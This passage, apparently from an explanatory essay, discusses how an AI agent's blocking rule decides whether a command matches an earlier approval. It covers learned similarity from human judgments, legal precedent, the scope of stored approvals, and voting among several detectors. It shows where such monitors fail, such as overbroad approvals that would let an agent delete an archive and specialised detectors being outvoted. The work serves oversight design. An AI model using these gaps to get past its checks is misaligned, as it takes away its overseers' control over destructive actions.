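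Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, did this with the movements of a robot arm. They trained an encoder to put the two movements that a person paired close together and the third further away. If $A$ and $P$ are the pair, $N$ is the third movement and $d$ is the squared distance between two encodings, each answer adds

$$\max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

to the error that training reduces, plus the same expression with $A$ and $P$ swapped. With a margin $\alpha$ of 0.3, distances of 0.4 within the pair and 0.5 to the third movement give an error of 0.2. The error disappears once the third movement is at least 0.3 further away than the pair are from each other.

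In simulations, a program answered the questions by comparing four known features, such as the arm's height above a table. For the robot arm, 100 answers were too few to be useful, but with 1,000, the encoder was a better basis for learning what a person wants than several alternatives, including encoders trained directly on people's preferences.

The researchers then recruited ten people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background, and asked each 100 questions. They used all 1,000 answers to train one encoder. It predicted the robot's distance from a table and a laptop about twice as well as an untrained encoder, and it was also a better basis for predicting which movements each person preferred. The results were nearly as good for a person whose similarity judgments the researchers had left out of the training, so the firm may not need to question every clerk.

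This is modest evidence. An untrained encoder is easy to beat, even though it was the best realistic alternative in the simulations, and the improvement over it was much smaller than in the simulations. Some people judged the movements differently when they changed the camera angle, and some had trouble when two movements matched in height but not in distance from the laptop. The researchers had also told everyone that the table and the laptop were what mattered, and they admit they almost "engineered" how people saw the task. Users could influence only the weights of the two features the researchers had chosen.

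Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, worked on a far larger scale. They started with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, who had looked at three pictures of objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The method has three steps:

1. Take an existing image encoder and learn a single transformation that rescales, mixes and shifts its coordinates so that it predicts people's answers better.
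2. Use this adjusted encoder, the "teacher", to answer ten million new questions about photographs.
3. Train other encoders to reproduce the teacher's answers.

The first step addresses a problem with cosine similarity described earlier, that rescaling a coordinate can change the nearest precedent. Here people's answers determine the scale. If $S_{ab}$ is the similarity of pictures $a$ and $b$, the encoder's probability that a person will pair them is

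$$\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ab}} + e^{S_{ac}} + e^{S_{bc}}}.$$

If three pairs have similarities of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The adjustment raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44% to 62%. Guessing gives 33%, and the best possible score is about 67%.

For a further test, the researchers collected new answers from 473 people and showed each set of pictures to five of them. The table gives the share of answers that matched the majority.

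| Pictures shown | One person against the others | Encoders before training | Encoders after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| All from one category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89% | 70–94% | Up to 93% |

An encoder can score higher than people because individuals often disagree with the majority. The trained encoders also did better on some ordinary tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs that computers tend to misclassify.

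But some of the improvement came from copying a better encoder rather than from human judgments. The researchers also trained encoders to copy the teacher as it was before they adjusted it to match people. For one image classifier, this training raised agreement with the original answers from 35% to 47%, about half the gain from the full method, which reached 60%.

For comparisons within a category, such as one fruit with another, the human data made even less difference. The same classifier's correlation with people's similarity ratings rose from 0.23 to 0.42 when it copied the unadjusted teacher, and to 0.45 with the full method. This matters for the firm because comparing two deletions may be more like comparing things within a category than across categories.

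The firm would also have to choose its questions carefully. Its 200 log entries form 1,313,400 possible groups of three. If two of the entries recorded the deletion of an only copy, about 3% of random groups would include at least one of them. Ten clerks who answered 100 questions each would then see such a deletion in about 30 of their 1,000 questions. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose their new test questions by category, so that the many dog breeds in their collection would not dominate. The firm could similarly include dangerous commands more often, but only if it already knew which commands were dangerous.

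### When people disagree

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives easy and hard examples of picking the odd one out of three things. When the three are a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people reliably pick the cake, but they disagree about lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle. Nothing suggests that any of their answers is a mistake, because the lemons and the gazelle are both natural, and the other pairs may have something else in common.

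Suppose the firm shows 100 clerks the proposed archive deletion, an approved temporary deletion and an approved move within the archive. Sixty pair the two deletions, and forty pair the two archive commands. If the firm records only the majority's answer, its metric will leave out the clerks' disagreement, much as the pathologists' vote did with theirs.

Muttenthaler and colleagues kept more of the disagreement. Each answer recorded only one choice, so they used a statistical model to estimate how likely people were to choose each pair, and trained the teacher to match those probabilities. Afterwards, the encoders were less certain about questions that people took longer to answer. For pictures from three different categories, the correlation between the encoders' uncertainty and people's response time rose from less than 0.2 to about 0.5.

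A metric trained this way would put the archive deletion only slightly closer to the temporary deletion than to the archive move. But a blocking rule must either allow the command or flag it, so the 60/40 split has to become a yes or a no. The firm could instead treat a split as a reason to ask, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator does when its models of a person disagree.

Even this would not protect a small group with special knowledge. Suppose only five of the 100 clerks have worked with the archive, and only they see the danger. The split is then 95 to 5, and the command looks uncontroversial. The firm could fit a separate metric for the archivists and flag any action that is new under theirs, but it would then have to decide which groups deserve their own metric. Muttenthaler and colleagues say that people's representations may vary between individuals and cultures, and that matching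 human judgment perfectly may not always be desirable because it has flaws and contradictions.

### How courts use precedent

Judges have long had to decide when an old case governs a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes cases that are the same, where the earlier is a precedent for the later, from cases that are merely similar, where a lawyer can argue by analogy. It reports no consensus on why arguments from precedent carry weight, or even on whether they should.

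Schauer (2007), in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, explains that an analogy may help someone make up her mind, but a binding precedent constrains her even if she thinks the earlier decision was wrong. An old approval has a similar effect in a blocking rule. When the agent finds a precedent, it goes ahead without asking, even if the clerk would refuse today.

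Schauer has in mind cases where the old decision and the new question are plainly identical. The firm could apply the same distinction with two thresholds. The agent would proceed when the match is very close. Looser matches would go to a clerk along with the old approval, which she could accept or reject as an analogy.

It is hard to say what an earlier decision covers. *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (Stevens, 2020) discusses *Dillon v. Legg*, an influential Californian case about a child killed in a car accident. The child's mother and sister saw it happen, and both claimed compensation for emotional distress. A ruling for the mother could be a precedent for mothers who see a driver kill their child, for close relatives who see a fatal accident, or for anyone who suffers distress because of someone else's carelessness. Only the second and third versions would cover a father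 who saw his son die, and only the third would cover a neighbour who heard the news by telephone.

Lawyers call this the problem of levels of generality. The same problem arises in deciding whether approval of `rm -r /tmp/build-0411` covers only that folder, all temporary folders or all deletions. According to Stevens, the court in *Dillon* chose to set a precedent without giving later courts determinate guidance on how to apply it.

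The advantage of leaving the question open is that a later court knows the facts of the new case, hears arguments from both sides and usually gives reasons that a higher court can review. A fixed metric settles every future comparison before anyone knows the facts, and a learned one comes with no reasons. But courts are slow and expensive, and they usually become involved after the harm. The firm could hold this kind of hearing for only a few actions, such as deletions in the archive.

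### What a stored approval covers

Software developers often set the level of generality in advance. Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command and let the user save the answer for reuse. The developer decides which commands a saved answer can cover, but the user may be thinking only about the command on the screen.

Suppose a clerk approves `rm -r /tmp/build-0411` and asks the agent to remember her answer.

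| What the program stores | What the agent may then do without asking |
|---|---|
| The exact command | Delete the same folder again, even if it has new contents |
| Deleting any folder in `/tmp` | Delete tomorrow's builds, and a colleague's temporary backup |
| Any `rm` command | Delete `/srv/archive/2019` |

The first option produces another question for every new build. A clerk who has answered forty of these questions has a good reason to choose the last option, which stops them but also removes the archive's protection. If she does, she has in effect chosen a similarity metric, probably without realising it. If the firm shares stored answers between users, she has chosen it for her colleagues too.

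The firm could make the choice more visible. Before storing an answer, the program could list a few real folders that the answer would let the agent delete, starting with the most valuable. It could also store the clerk's reason and an expiry date. A reason such as "old builds only" would make what she meant to approve clearer to the next person than the command does. These measures take time, though, and people who see the same list every day may stop reading it.

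### Using several metrics at once

If no single chooser is reliable, the firm could run several metrics side by side, perhaps one from the developer, one fitted to the archivists' judgments and one that a regulator requires. The simplest rule is to let any of them block an action. Suppose there are ten detectors, each of which flags 2% of ordinary actions, and their errors are independent. An ordinary action passes all ten with probability $0.98^{10}$, so the share they flag is

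$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%.$$

If the agent proposes 200 ordinary actions a day, the clerks will face about 37 false alarms instead of four. Bringing the combined false-alarm rate back to 2% would require each detector to flag only about 0.2% of ordinary actions, and each would then miss more dangerous ones.

Real detectors are rarely independent. If all ten flagged exactly the same ordinary actions, the total would stay at 2%, but the extra detectors might add little protection. Detectors built on the same encoder are likely to miss many of the same actions.

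The firm could also require two or three detectors to agree. Whether this is wise depends on how likely each detector is to flag a dangerous action. In the third column below, each detector has a 30% chance of flagging the dangerous action. In the last column, one specialised detector has a 90% chance, and the other nine flag it no more often than they flag an ordinary action.

| Detectors needed to block | Ordinary actions flagged | Danger that all can partly detect | Danger that only one can detect |
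|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18% | 97% | 92% |
| Two | 1.6% | 85% | 15% |
| Three | 0.09% | 62% | 1% |

Requiring two votes works very well for the first kind of danger, since it removes most false alarms and few correct ones. It works badly for the second kind, because if only the archivists' metric detects the loss of an only copy, the other nine will usually outvote it.

A compromise is to let a few detectors block actions on their own and require two votes from the rest. With two such detectors and eight ordinary ones, the firm would flag about 5% of ordinary actions. It would catch at least 90% of the deletions that only the archivists' metric can detect if that metric is one of the two, but about 15% if it is one of the eight.
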